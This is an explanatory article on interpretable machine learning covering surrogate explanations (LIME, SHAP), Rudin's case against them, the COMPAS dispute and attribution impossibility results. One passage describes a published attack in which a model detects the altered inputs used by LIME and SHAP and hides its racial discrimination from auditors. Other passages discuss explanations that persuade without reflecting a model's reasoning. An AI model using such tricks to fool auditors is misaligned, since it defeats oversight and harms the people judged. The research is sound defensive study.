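# Interpretable machine learning: mathematical description and human-readable explanation

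## What interpretable machine learning tries to explain, and for whom

Interpretable machine learning is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to make trained models understandable to people. A machine learning model learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and it can work very well even when nobody can say in ordinary terms why it gives the answers it does. Some researchers build models that are simple enough to follow from the start. Others explain an existing model with a formula, a picture, a simpler model or a few sentences of text. The field is also called explainable AI, though researchers disagree about whether the two names mean the same thing.

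Anyone who has a copy of a trained model can read every number in it and repeat every step of its calculations, but doing so gives them little understanding of the model.

### A trained model and its numbers

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as any fixed function that produces a prediction from an input, given a set of parameters. The input might be the pixels of a photograph or a patient's test results. The parameters are numbers already set by fitting the function to earlier data, a process called training. By this definition, Newton's law of gravitation is a model, with the gravitational constant as its parameter, and so is a language model with billions of parameters. Gambhir and colleagues, who write for physicists, take it as an axiom that the two are the same kind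 of object and differ only in size.

Most models that people find hard to understand are neural networks. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the standard construction. A network has many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function, the activation function, to the sum. A common choice leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Each layer passes its activations to the next, and the last layer gives the output.

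The weights and biases are the network's parameters. During training, a learning algorithm repeatedly runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. Researchers then test the network on examples not used in training. If it does well, they keep the parameters and use the network.

In a sense, anyone with a copy of a trained neural network knows everything about it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that after training, the full set of weights and elementary operations completely describes it. Yet they say nobody can explain how the network classifies an image as a cat or a dog, beyond pointing to those weights. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational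 Opacity* (2024) calls such a network transparent only in a "numerically trivial sense", since a person can inspect the weights but cannot survey them.

A network of two neurons is enough to show the gap. Call its inputs x and y and its neurons P and Q, and set the biases to zero:

P = max(0, 4x − 4y)

Q = max(0, 0.5y − 0.5x)

output = 0.25P + 2Q

Those three lines, with their six weights, are the whole model. When x = 7 and y = 4, P is 12, Q is 0 and the output is 3. When x = 2 and y = 10, P is 0, Q is 4 and the output is 8. Anyone could correctly calculate the output by hand for any pair of numbers, and could do so for quite a while before noticing that the network computes the distance between x and y. P supplies the difference when x is larger, and Q does when y is larger.

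The sentence "it gives the distance between the two inputs" follows from the three lines, so it adds no information to them. But someone who understands it can immediately see that swapping the inputs doesn't change the output, and that two equal inputs always give zero. The individual weights are of little help in understanding this. If both 4s were changed to 400 and the 0.25 to 0.0025, the network would compute exactly the same function, so a reader can't learn what it computes from the 4 alone.

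Here a short description exists, and a patient reader can find it. Neither is guaranteed for a network with billions of parameters. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) acknowledges that a satisfying description of every trained network may not be possible, but argues that we should at least expect one more compressed than a list of all the weights and activity values. Much of the field works on that assumption.

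### Why size defeats the reader

Jenna Burrell's influential 2016 paper gives three reasons why algorithms are opaque, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) restates. A company or a state may deliberately keep a system secret. The people trying to read it may lack the technical training. Or mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions may not match the scale and style of human reasoning. Disclosure would solve the first problem and education the second, but the third would remain even if every reader were an expert with full access.

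The learning algorithm adjusts all the weights together in whatever direction reduces the error. Nothing in that procedure favours individual weights that correspond to things people have words for. The reader therefore faces two obstacles, the number of factors and their unfamiliarity. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, notes that a comprehensible model must limit the factors it presents, since too many overwhelm human cognition. It also observes that a person may learn which properties of the world a model tracks, and even what each unit contributes to tracking them, and still find the properties inscrutable or gerrymandered, that is, grouped in ways no one would have thought of.

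An explanation of a model leaves things out because the model has too many quantities to follow, and it uses familiar words for quantities that are unfamiliar. Some critics object that people then mistake the word for the quantity it describes. Omission and the use of familiar words are probably both unavoidable, and either can go wrong.

Interpretability research has mostly studied the finished model, but one could instead study how training produced it. Lillicrap and Kording think that, for now, we understand networks best through the rules by which they develop and learn. However, a training run can be hard to understand even when the training program is short. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, drawing on the philosopher Anders Søgaard, separates the question of why a model gives a certain output for a certain input from the question of how the training data led to its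 particular parameters, and finds machine learning opaque in both respects. The final parameters can depend even on the order of the training examples. Stein and Raidl similarly argue that small differences in the starting weights may grow into large ones during training, and they suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible.

### What people want explanations for

Many software systems need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the examples of ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, where either mistakes have minor consequences or people trust the system after long study and use. They argue that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. For example, a lender may want a fair model for loan approval but be unable to write down everything that "fair"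 covers. Similarly, engineers cannot list every scenario in which a self-driving car might fail, so they cannot establish its safety by testing each one and must check the system's reasoning instead.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering how models are scored. The usual scores only compare a model's predictions with the right answers, so people who have the score and still ask for an interpretation must care about something it leaves out. Lipton reviewed the literature to find out what that was. He found that the motives were "diverse and occasionally discordant" and that the word "interpretable" had no agreed technical meaning.

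Trust is the reason papers most readily give for interpretability, but it is a weak reason if trust only means confidence that a model performs well, because a good enough accuracy figure can provide that confidence without interpretability. Lipton suggests that trust could also mean willingness to hand over control, in which case it matters which cases a model gets wrong as well as how many. Handing over control does no extra harm if the model fails only where people would also fail, but a model that fails on cases people find easy needs human supervision.

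The case for finding errors is firmer because there are documented examples. Lipton retells one from a 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues, in which a model for predicting the risk of death from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was correct in the data, because doctors treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the treatment that made the prediction true. Accuracy scores on past patients would not have revealed the problem, but a doctor who could see how the model handled asthma would have been puzzled at once. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, adds the case of neural networks that were trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but were actually picking up which hospital had taken the image.

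The same work gives an example relevant to fairness. A widely used health risk score underestimated how ill Black patients were because its designers had it predict the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care. The flaw was in the choice of what to predict, and one plain sentence describing that choice would have exposed it without anyone examining the parameters.

People affected by automated decisions may also have a legal right to know the reasons for them. When Lipton wrote, new European Union regulations proposed a "right to explanation", and he asked how anyone could tell whether such an explanation was correct and not merely soothing. Because the regulations also called for people to be able to challenge decisions, he concluded that a useful explanation would have to make claims that could be proven false and offer some way to change the decision if they were.

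Scientists may care little about individual predictions and hope instead that the model has learned a regularity nobody knew about. Lipton cautions that models learn associations, such as the one between smoking and lung cancer, and that an unobserved factor may cause both of the associated variables. Interpreting a model can therefore suggest a hypothesis, but an experiment still has to test it.

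These aims do conflict. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, has cited interpretability as a reason for using a simple statistical formula. Borrowers can change some of the factors in that formula, such as the ratio of debt to available credit, without becoming more likely to repay, and the company has published advice on improving one's score. This openness helps applicants who want reasons, but it can make the score less accurate for the lender. Lipton also worries that insisting on transparent models to win doctors' trust could hold back more accurate ones that would help patients more.

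People also call models "interpretable" for different reasons, and Lipton separates several properties they often confuse. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, as with the two-neuron network above. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if we understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for instance, that it will settle on a single solution. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, is not simulatable if it has thousands of inputs, even though linear models are generally considered interpretable and neural networks are not. Its weights can also mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to the risk of flu may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or weak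 immunity.

Some years later, Chen and colleagues wrote in ACM Queue that the field's stated goals were still too broad to test, and they proposed narrowing them. In their example, the goal of "debugging" an image model becomes determining whether it detects tennis rackets by looking at the racket or at the person who usually holds one, which a method can get right or wrong.

### Different people, different questions

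People want explanations for different reasons, and an explanation that serves one person may be no use to another. Hatherley (2023), in *Data over dialogue*, a thesis on AI in medicine, cites the philosopher Carl Zednik, who thinks that each group with a stake in a model faces its own black box problem. A physician would learn almost nothing from an account written for programmers, though an auditor could use it. Demands also vary within a profession. In interviews Hatherley cites, some medical practitioners wanted an AI system to be as accurate as possible, while others only wanted it to draw their attention to suspicious regions of an image, which a pathologist would then examine anyway.

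A patient may instead need to know which outcome a ranking is based on. IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked cancer treatments by how likely they were to prolong life. Someone who cares more about the quality of their remaining years needs to know that, and would gain little from learning how the system produced the ranking.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to learn what people generally expect when they ask why. He had noticed that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuitions. His first finding is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they expected. A loan applicant, for example, wants to know why the bank refused the loan instead of approving it. *Explainable AI* (2017)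 notes that this makes the explainer's job easier, because the explainer only has to know what separates the two cases and may not need to know all the causes of either.

People also rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a possibly infinite number, and cognitive biases influence the choice. Explanation is also social, because the explainer transfers knowledge to a listener based on what the explainer thinks the listener already believes. Miller adds that citing causes works better than citing probabilities. A statistical generalisation doesn't satisfy people unless the explanation also gives a cause for the generalisation.

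Most of this is advice about what to leave out. The complete description of a network contains no contrast, selects nothing and is not adapted to the reader, so it fails on every point as an everyday explanation. But Miller's survey concentrates on everyday explanations, the kind people give for particular events. Its findings apply more to the loan applicant than to a researcher who is trying to work out what algorithm a network runs and may be happy to spend weeks on the answer.

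### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

If explanations have to omit things, someone has to judge whether what remains is good. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in 2017 that much of the field relied on researchers knowing a good explanation when they saw one, and proposed three levels of evaluation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call the most demanding kind of evaluation application-grounded. Researchers give explanations to experts doing their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses, and test whether the work improves, for example through fewer errors or less discrimination. A proper comparison would include explanations written by people. Since experts' time is expensive, researchers can instead run human-grounded tests, which use lay people and simplified tasks. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what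 would have to change in the input to change the output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores explanations by a formal proxy for quality, such as how few factors a model uses. It costs less, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy corresponds to something people find understandable.

Even tests at the top level of this scheme can fail to detect false explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing models, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its result. They imagine a system that explains its answers with a heat-map, which colours the words in the input text that supposedly mattered.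 The heat-map highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking heat-maps and distrust the silly ones, so they make better decisions. The explanations would therefore pass a test on a real task with real users, although none of them reflects how the system reached its answer.

The example is artificial, but ordinary methods carry a similar risk. Lipton describes a game-playing system in which one model chose the moves and a second model, trained on comments by human players, put the strategy into words. Training rewarded the second model for sounding like the players, and nothing in the set-up ensured that its comments were true of the first model. Jacovi and Goldberg think the danger is greatest when an explanation is believable and the stakes are high, as when a judge assumes that an explanation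 of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend describes the model's actual reasoning.

It is also easy to produce an explanation that is as faithful as possible but persuades nobody, such as a printout of every weight and activation.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot measure its faithfulness, because people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. That is too strong for a network of two neurons, where anyone can check the explanation by doing the algebra. It seems right for a large network, so researchers have to test the explanation against the model itself. To test a heat-map, they can delete the words it ranks highest and see whether the output changes, although this assumes that each word contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models that their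 makers call interpretable by design. They treat Cynthia Rudin's case for such models as a claim that needs checking, and recall that researchers thought attention, a component of language models that weights some words above others, was interpretable in itself until later work cast doubt on it.

They do not think any explanation will pass perfectly. An explanation approximates the model and so loses information, so a determined critic will always find some input on which the two differ. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and over which inputs. For example, suppose someone tests the two-neuron network only on pairs in which x is the larger number, and reports that it subtracts y from x. The report is plausible, and it is exactly right for half of the possible inputs. For the other half it gets the sign wrong, and a reader could not discover this from the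 report alone.

### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

Jacovi and Goldberg use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, as many writers do. Others have tried to distinguish the terms but disagree about how. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks are already explainable by the ordinary standards of the philosophy of science. In their view, a derivation from a billion premises is no less an explanation than a derivation from a few, though it is harder to understand. They use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that people can understand better.

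Gambhir and colleagues (2026) use interpretability to mean whether someone can grasp or approximate how a model's outputs depend on its inputs and parameters. They use explainability to mean whether someone can connect that structure with what is already known about the subject. We interpret the two-neuron network when we work out that it computes a distance. If we then learn that x and y are readings from two thermometers in the same room, we can explain the output as a measure of how far the instruments disagree. Gambhir and colleagues regard interpretation without explanation as fairly common. For example, physicists can inspect the patterns that part of an image network responds to and still be unable to relate them to anything physical. They think explanation without interpretation hardly exists, because one has to identify something in a model before one can say what it corresponds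 to in the world.

Erasmus and colleagues treat interpretation as a way to improve an existing explanation, while Gambhir and colleagues treat it as the basis for an explanation. Lipton asked in 2016 that anyone who calls a model interpretable say which meaning they intend, a request that still applies ten years later.

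## Explaining a complex model with a simpler one

When a model is too large to follow, researchers can record its outputs for many inputs and fit a small model, called a surrogate, to those inputs and outputs. They then study the surrogate in place of the original. The surrogate learns to reproduce the large model's outputs, including its mistakes.

Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Any ML Model?*, think that almost all explanation algorithms explain a complex model with some kind of simpler one. They list seven questions a woman might ask after her spam filter rejects an email, including how the filter came to be built as it was, why its verdict differs from hers, and what makes something spam. They conclude that current algorithms help with only one, which is how to represent the filter as a simple function of things she can recognise, such as words or the sender's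 address. There may be no such function, or there may be several that fit about equally well.

Simpler surrogate models generally match the original model less closely. A surrogate for a whole model therefore tends to be either inaccurate or hard to read. The best-known methods avoid this problem by explaining one prediction at a time.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. Call the model f and the input x. From a family of simple models, LIME chooses the model g that minimises

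L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g approximates f in the neighbourhood of x, and πₓ defines that neighbourhood by giving nearby inputs more weight. Ω measures how complicated g is, for example by counting the non-zero weights in a linear model. Without Ω, the best g could be as complicated as f.

Suppose f sorts newsgroup posts by topic. LIME treats each word in a post as a switch that is on when the word is present. It makes thousands of altered posts by turning random sets of switches off, and runs f on each of them. An altered post z at distance D from the original gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets the width of the neighbourhood, so light edits count for more than drastic ones. LIME then picks a handful of words and gives each a number, so that adding up the numbers for the words present comes as close as possible to f's output. "Close" here means a small weighted squared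 error:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all the altered posts, and z′ is the list of switch settings for z. The user gets a short list of words, each with a positive or negative weight. For photographs, the switches grey out patches of similar pixels.

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models that used at most ten words for any prediction, so they knew which words it should find. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. They then explained a model that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on posts it had not trained on. The explanation listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The model's accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. A version trained without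 many of the misleading words scored lower on the original test but reached 69.0% on the web pages.

The best-known experiment in "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, used a deliberately bad model for telling wolves from huskies. The model was trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Twenty-seven graduate students who had studied machine learning saw ten of its predictions. Ten students trusted the model at first, but only three did after seeing LIME's explanations, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

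This is good evidence that LIME can expose a flaw that highlighted patches can show. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no set of patches will explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A linear g may also fail if f bends sharply even close to x. Because LIME samples its altered inputs at random, two runs can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty.

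### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's users have to choose the distance measure and the width of the neighbourhood, and no theory tells them how. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a more principled approach from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In their method, SHAP, the players are the input's features (its individual properties, such as a borrower's age or income) and the payoff is the model's output. The Shapley value of feature i is

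φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. The term f(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in output when we add feature i to S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. So φᵢ is the average change in output when we reveal feature i, if we reveal the features one at a time in a random order.

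Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain a model's output as a sum of credits given to its features, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the credits and the starting output add up to the model's actual output. Missingness means that an absent feature gets no credit. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its credit doesn't fall. LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy, consistency or both. However, the kind of regression LIME uses can produce Shapley values with a different choice of weights, and Lundberg and Lee call this version Kernel SHAP.

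The proof doesn't specify what f(S) should be, and most models can't run with some of their inputs missing. SHAP uses the average of the model's outputs over the values the missing features might take as f(S). To make the calculation easier, users often assume that the features are independent. The average can then include impossible combinations of values, such as an 18-year-old with thirty years of work experience.

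### One function, several correct answers

A function with two inputs, such as f = x₁ × x₂, is enough to show how the methods differ. We can compare them at the point (2, 1), where f is 2.

The slope of f in the x₁ direction equals x₂, which is 1 here. The slope in the x₂ direction equals x₁, which is 2. The linear surrogate with the same value and slopes as f at this point is

g = x₁ + 2x₂ − 2

This example is simplified, because LIME would estimate such a surrogate from samples and usually works with on-off variables. Near the point, g approximates f closely. At (2.1, 1.1), g gives 2.3 and f gives 2.31. Farther away, at (4, 3), g gives 8 and f gives 12.

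The pair of slopes (1, 2) is the gradient, which researchers often use as an attribution. Under this attribution, x₂ matters twice as much as x₁.

To compute the Shapley values, we set missing inputs to zero. Then f is 2 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. Whichever input we reveal first adds 0, and the second adds 2, so averaging over the two orders gives each input a credit of 1. Integrated Gradients averages the slope of f with respect to each input along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the distance the input moved. It also gives each input a credit of 1.

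Suppose a missing input counts as 1 instead of 0. Revealing x₁ takes the output from 1 to 2 in either order, and revealing x₂ changes nothing because its actual value is also 1. So x₁ gets a credit of 1 and x₂ gets none, although f is most sensitive to x₂.

These calculations are all correct, but they measure different things. We can use the gradient to find which input to nudge for the largest change in the output. Shapley values divide the difference between this output and the output at a baseline among the inputs, so they depend on the baseline. Someone given two "importance" scores can't know what to do with them without knowing what each one measures.

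Data scientists regularly see explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues published interviews with 25 data scientists, most of whom had encountered such disagreements. The interviewees had no agreed way to resolve them and often used rules of thumb, such as preferring a method they already knew.

### Rudin's argument against surrogates

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people who make high-stakes decisions shouldn't rely on such explanations at all. She reasons that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equal to the model, so we could discard the original and keep the explanation. If the explanation is simpler than anything that computes the same function, it must therefore be wrong for some inputs. A surrogate that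 agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users who can't tell which cases fall in the 10% have reason to distrust it in every case.

This argument is hard to fault when a surrogate stands in for a whole model. The two-neuron network of the previous section can be described exactly as the distance between its inputs, but Rudin would say that the network was interpretable all along and that we should just use the formula. The argument is weaker against local explanations. The slopes (1, 2) are exactly right for f at the point (2, 1) and imply nothing about (4, 3). Local explanations become false when readers apply them where they don't hold, though readers may well do this if nobody tells them the limits.

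Rudin's second point is that a surrogate can closely match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model works. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Race is correlated with both in the American data, so a surrogate that used race could imitate such a model quite well. Its explanation, that the model predicts a person's arrest because the person is black, would be false. Rudin prefers to call surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

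### The dispute over COMPAS

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its owner, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula secret. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a 2016 investigation in which journalists matched the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with later arrests. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict who got a medium or high score. After they controlled for age, sex, earlier offences and later reoffending, black defendants were still 45% more likely than white ones to get such a score.

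That regression was a surrogate, so its use of race may not mean that COMPAS used race. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct part of the formula instead. According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, the score includes age multiplied by a fixed weight. If so, the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line, because the people who receive them should differ only in age, with no criminal record before the current arrest and the lowest-risk answers to everything else. But the researchers found a bent line, on which the lowest general score fell by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 a year from then to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

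They then subtracted this age effect and tried to predict what was left, with and without race as an input. One type of model had a typical error of 0.524 with race and 0.533 without it. Because including race barely reduced the error, they proposed that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

Rudin and colleagues say that ProPublica's analysis failed because it assumed a linear effect of age. The published regression instead sorts defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), but these are wide enough that a similar problem could arise. The regression treats a defendant of 26 like one of 44, and black defendants in the data tended to be younger, so the race variable could have picked up some of the effect of age.

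Their own reconstruction is also uncertain. They had no answers to the 22 questionnaire items about work, education and drug use. After they removed the effect of age, criminal history explained surprisingly little of what remained. They acknowledge that only the designers could confirm their hypotheses.

Northpointe replied that the formula in its guide was an informal description that left out transformations of the variables. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, answered, "It is an equation!" and took the reply as a sign that they had been right about age. The two sides also disagreed about the number of inputs. Critics often said 137, the length of the questionnaire, but in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant puts the number at six and says that most of the other items assess defendants' needs.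 Rudin and colleagues accept that the score for violent crime uses at most 26 items.

This also affects Rudin's objection that long forms lead to typing errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 23% of forms with 26 entries. Even 23% is bad if the form helps decide whether someone goes to jail.

ProPublica also reported error rates, which don't depend on any surrogate. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. A model can produce such a gap without using race. Rudin and colleagues found that a model based only on age would be as unfair as COMPAS by this standard. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, written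 by criminologists, rejects ProPublica's conclusion that the score is biased. *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) warns that data sets of this kind can contain many measurement biases and errors.

COMPAS is an imperfect test of Rudin's case against explaining complex models, because its opacity comes from secrecy. She says it would probably count as interpretable if Northpointe published it. But the dispute shows how little we can conclude from a good fit. In work that Rudin and colleagues cite, Fisher and others searched all the models of a certain kind that imitate COMPAS well for those that rely on race the most and the least. If both kinds fit, we can't tell from the fit alone which resembles the original.

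### A three-rule alternative and the Rashomon set

Rudin's proposal is to use models that need no separate explanation. For the Broward County data she offers this one:

- If the person is aged 18–20 and male, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
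- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The CORELS algorithm, described in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017), found these rules. It searches for the list that minimises the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. The penalty was 0.005, so a rule has to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point to be included. There are far too many possible lists to check one by one, so CORELS calculates the best score that any extension of a partial list could achieve, and drops the partial list if that score isn't good enough. When it finishes, it has proved that no other list of the permitted kind scores better on the training data.

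Angelino and colleagues split the data in ten different ways, trained a rule list on each split and tested it on the held-out cases. The lists were nearly identical, and their average accuracy was 66.5%, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. Seven other standard learning algorithms and one rival rule-list method did about as well.

These figures are not impressive, since someone who predicted that nobody in ProPublica's main sample would reoffend would have been right 54% of the time. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes a study by Dressel and Farid in which 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of defendants and were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. The rule list also has about the same racial gap in error rates as COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues value the rule list because anyone can see what it does and object to it, but they don't recommend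 that courts adopt it.

Rudin gives a general reason to doubt that simpler models must be less accurate. The Rashomon set for a dataset is the set of all models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. A limited amount of data isn't enough to identify one best model, so the set may be large and contain models that work in very different ways. A larger and more varied set is more likely to include a simple model. When quite different algorithms perform about equally well on the same data, as they did in Broward County, it suggests that the set is large.

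A large set is likely, but not guaranteed, to include a simple model, and even if it does, finding that model can be a hard computational problem. But Rudin gives examples from other fields. In 2018 FICO held a credit-scoring competition whose entrants were told to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well, and one won a prize. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by reading its models to find errors in the data and then correcting them.

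The existence of many good models supports Rudin's argument in two ways. It is more plausible that a simple and accurate model exists, and surrogates are less trustworthy because many different ones may imitate the same model equally well.

### Images and language

Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. Critics can reply that this leaves out the models people find hardest to understand. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Neural networks do well on images because they construct their own features.

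Rudin doesn't think existing explanations of neural networks are good enough, though she agrees that the networks have brought large gains in image recognition and that counting pixels doesn't show how interpretable a model is. A saliency map, a heat map for images, may look almost the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute", and some maps hardly change when researchers replace a network's trained weights with random ones.

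Rudin's alternative is a network with an added prototype layer. During training, this layer picks out parts of training images that are typical of a class, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. To classify a new photograph, the network measures how closely parts of it resemble the stored examples and adds up the weighted similarities. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were derived from. The comparisons are steps in the calculation, so the explanation can't be wrong about which comparisons the network made. But ordinary layers still compute the similarity, so a person may learn that two patches are similar without learning whether the similarity is in colour, texture or something that has no name.

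For language, the reply seems right, at least for now. Rudin's examples are rule lists, scoring systems and image networks, and no known rule list can translate a letter or write a program. The Rashomon argument gives little reason to expect one, because it relies on very different algorithms doing about equally well, and in language large neural networks are far ahead. Rudin suggests that regulators could forbid black boxes in some high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. That rule might remove COMPAS from the courts, but it wouldn't affect language models.

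### What attributions can and cannot guarantee

Some weaknesses of surrogates are serious. LIME and SHAP both explain a model by running it on altered inputs, many of which look unlike any real case. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this to hide a model's discrimination. They trained a detector to tell real inputs from altered ones and built it into a model that used only race to assess real defendants but a harmless feature to assess altered inputs. LIME and SHAP then tended to attribute the model's predictions to the harmless feature. An auditor who relied on these explanations could have approved a model that discriminated against every black defendant.

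Attributions can also mislead when nobody is trying to cheat. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have had alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

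The difficulty appears even with a single feature. The functions f = x and h = 3x − 2x² both equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so any complete method must give x an attribution of 1 in both cases. But if we increase x slightly from 1, f goes up and h goes down. Someone who has only the attribution can't tell which will happen, whereas the gradient, which is 1 for f and −1 for h, shows the direction of change.

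Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of reading complete and linear attributions can guarantee better than random guessing about whether raising a feature will raise or lower the output, provided the models are flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are. A user who ignores the explanation and, with probability p, guesses that the output will rise is right about rising models with probability p and about falling ones with probability 1 − p. These two success rates add up to 1, and using the attributions cannot guarantee a higher total. The same limit applies to judging whether a model is sensitive to a feature at all.

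This result describes the worst case, and SHAP's attributions do work for linear models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found that the methods often failed on average, both in a mathematical analysis of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard data sets. They cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers made an inference that the theorem rules out, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on a trial's measured result.

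*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions to single features can fail even for much simpler functions, and proves that this can happen when just one group of features is correlated. It also gives a positive result for methods that assign credit to groups. The product x₁ × x₂ suggests why groups might help. With a baseline of zero, replacing either input with its baseline makes the product zero. If the product is 2, it is therefore more natural to credit the pair with 2 than to credit each input with 1.

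Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and running the model many times to answer it. For example, to check whether a model that reads X-rays relies on a watermark, one can alter the watermark in many images and see whether the predictions change. This takes more computing than producing a single explanation, and it tests only what someone thought to check.

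## Small networks that do arithmetic: rival accounts of the same weights

LIME and SHAP work from a model's inputs and outputs, while researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's parameters and activations which algorithm it runs. They have come closest to a complete answer for very small networks that do arithmetic, where the right answers are known and a researcher can run the network on every possible input. Even so, researchers have published several different accounts of how the same kinds of network work.

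The usual task is modular addition. Adding two numbers modulo p means dividing their sum by p and keeping the remainder. On a clock face p is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1.

### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. The network receives the numbers 0 to 112 as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in its input indicates that 5 comes after 4. It turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding. An attention layer combines the embeddings of the two inputs, a layer of 512 neurons processes the result, and a final step scores each of the 113 possible answers. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

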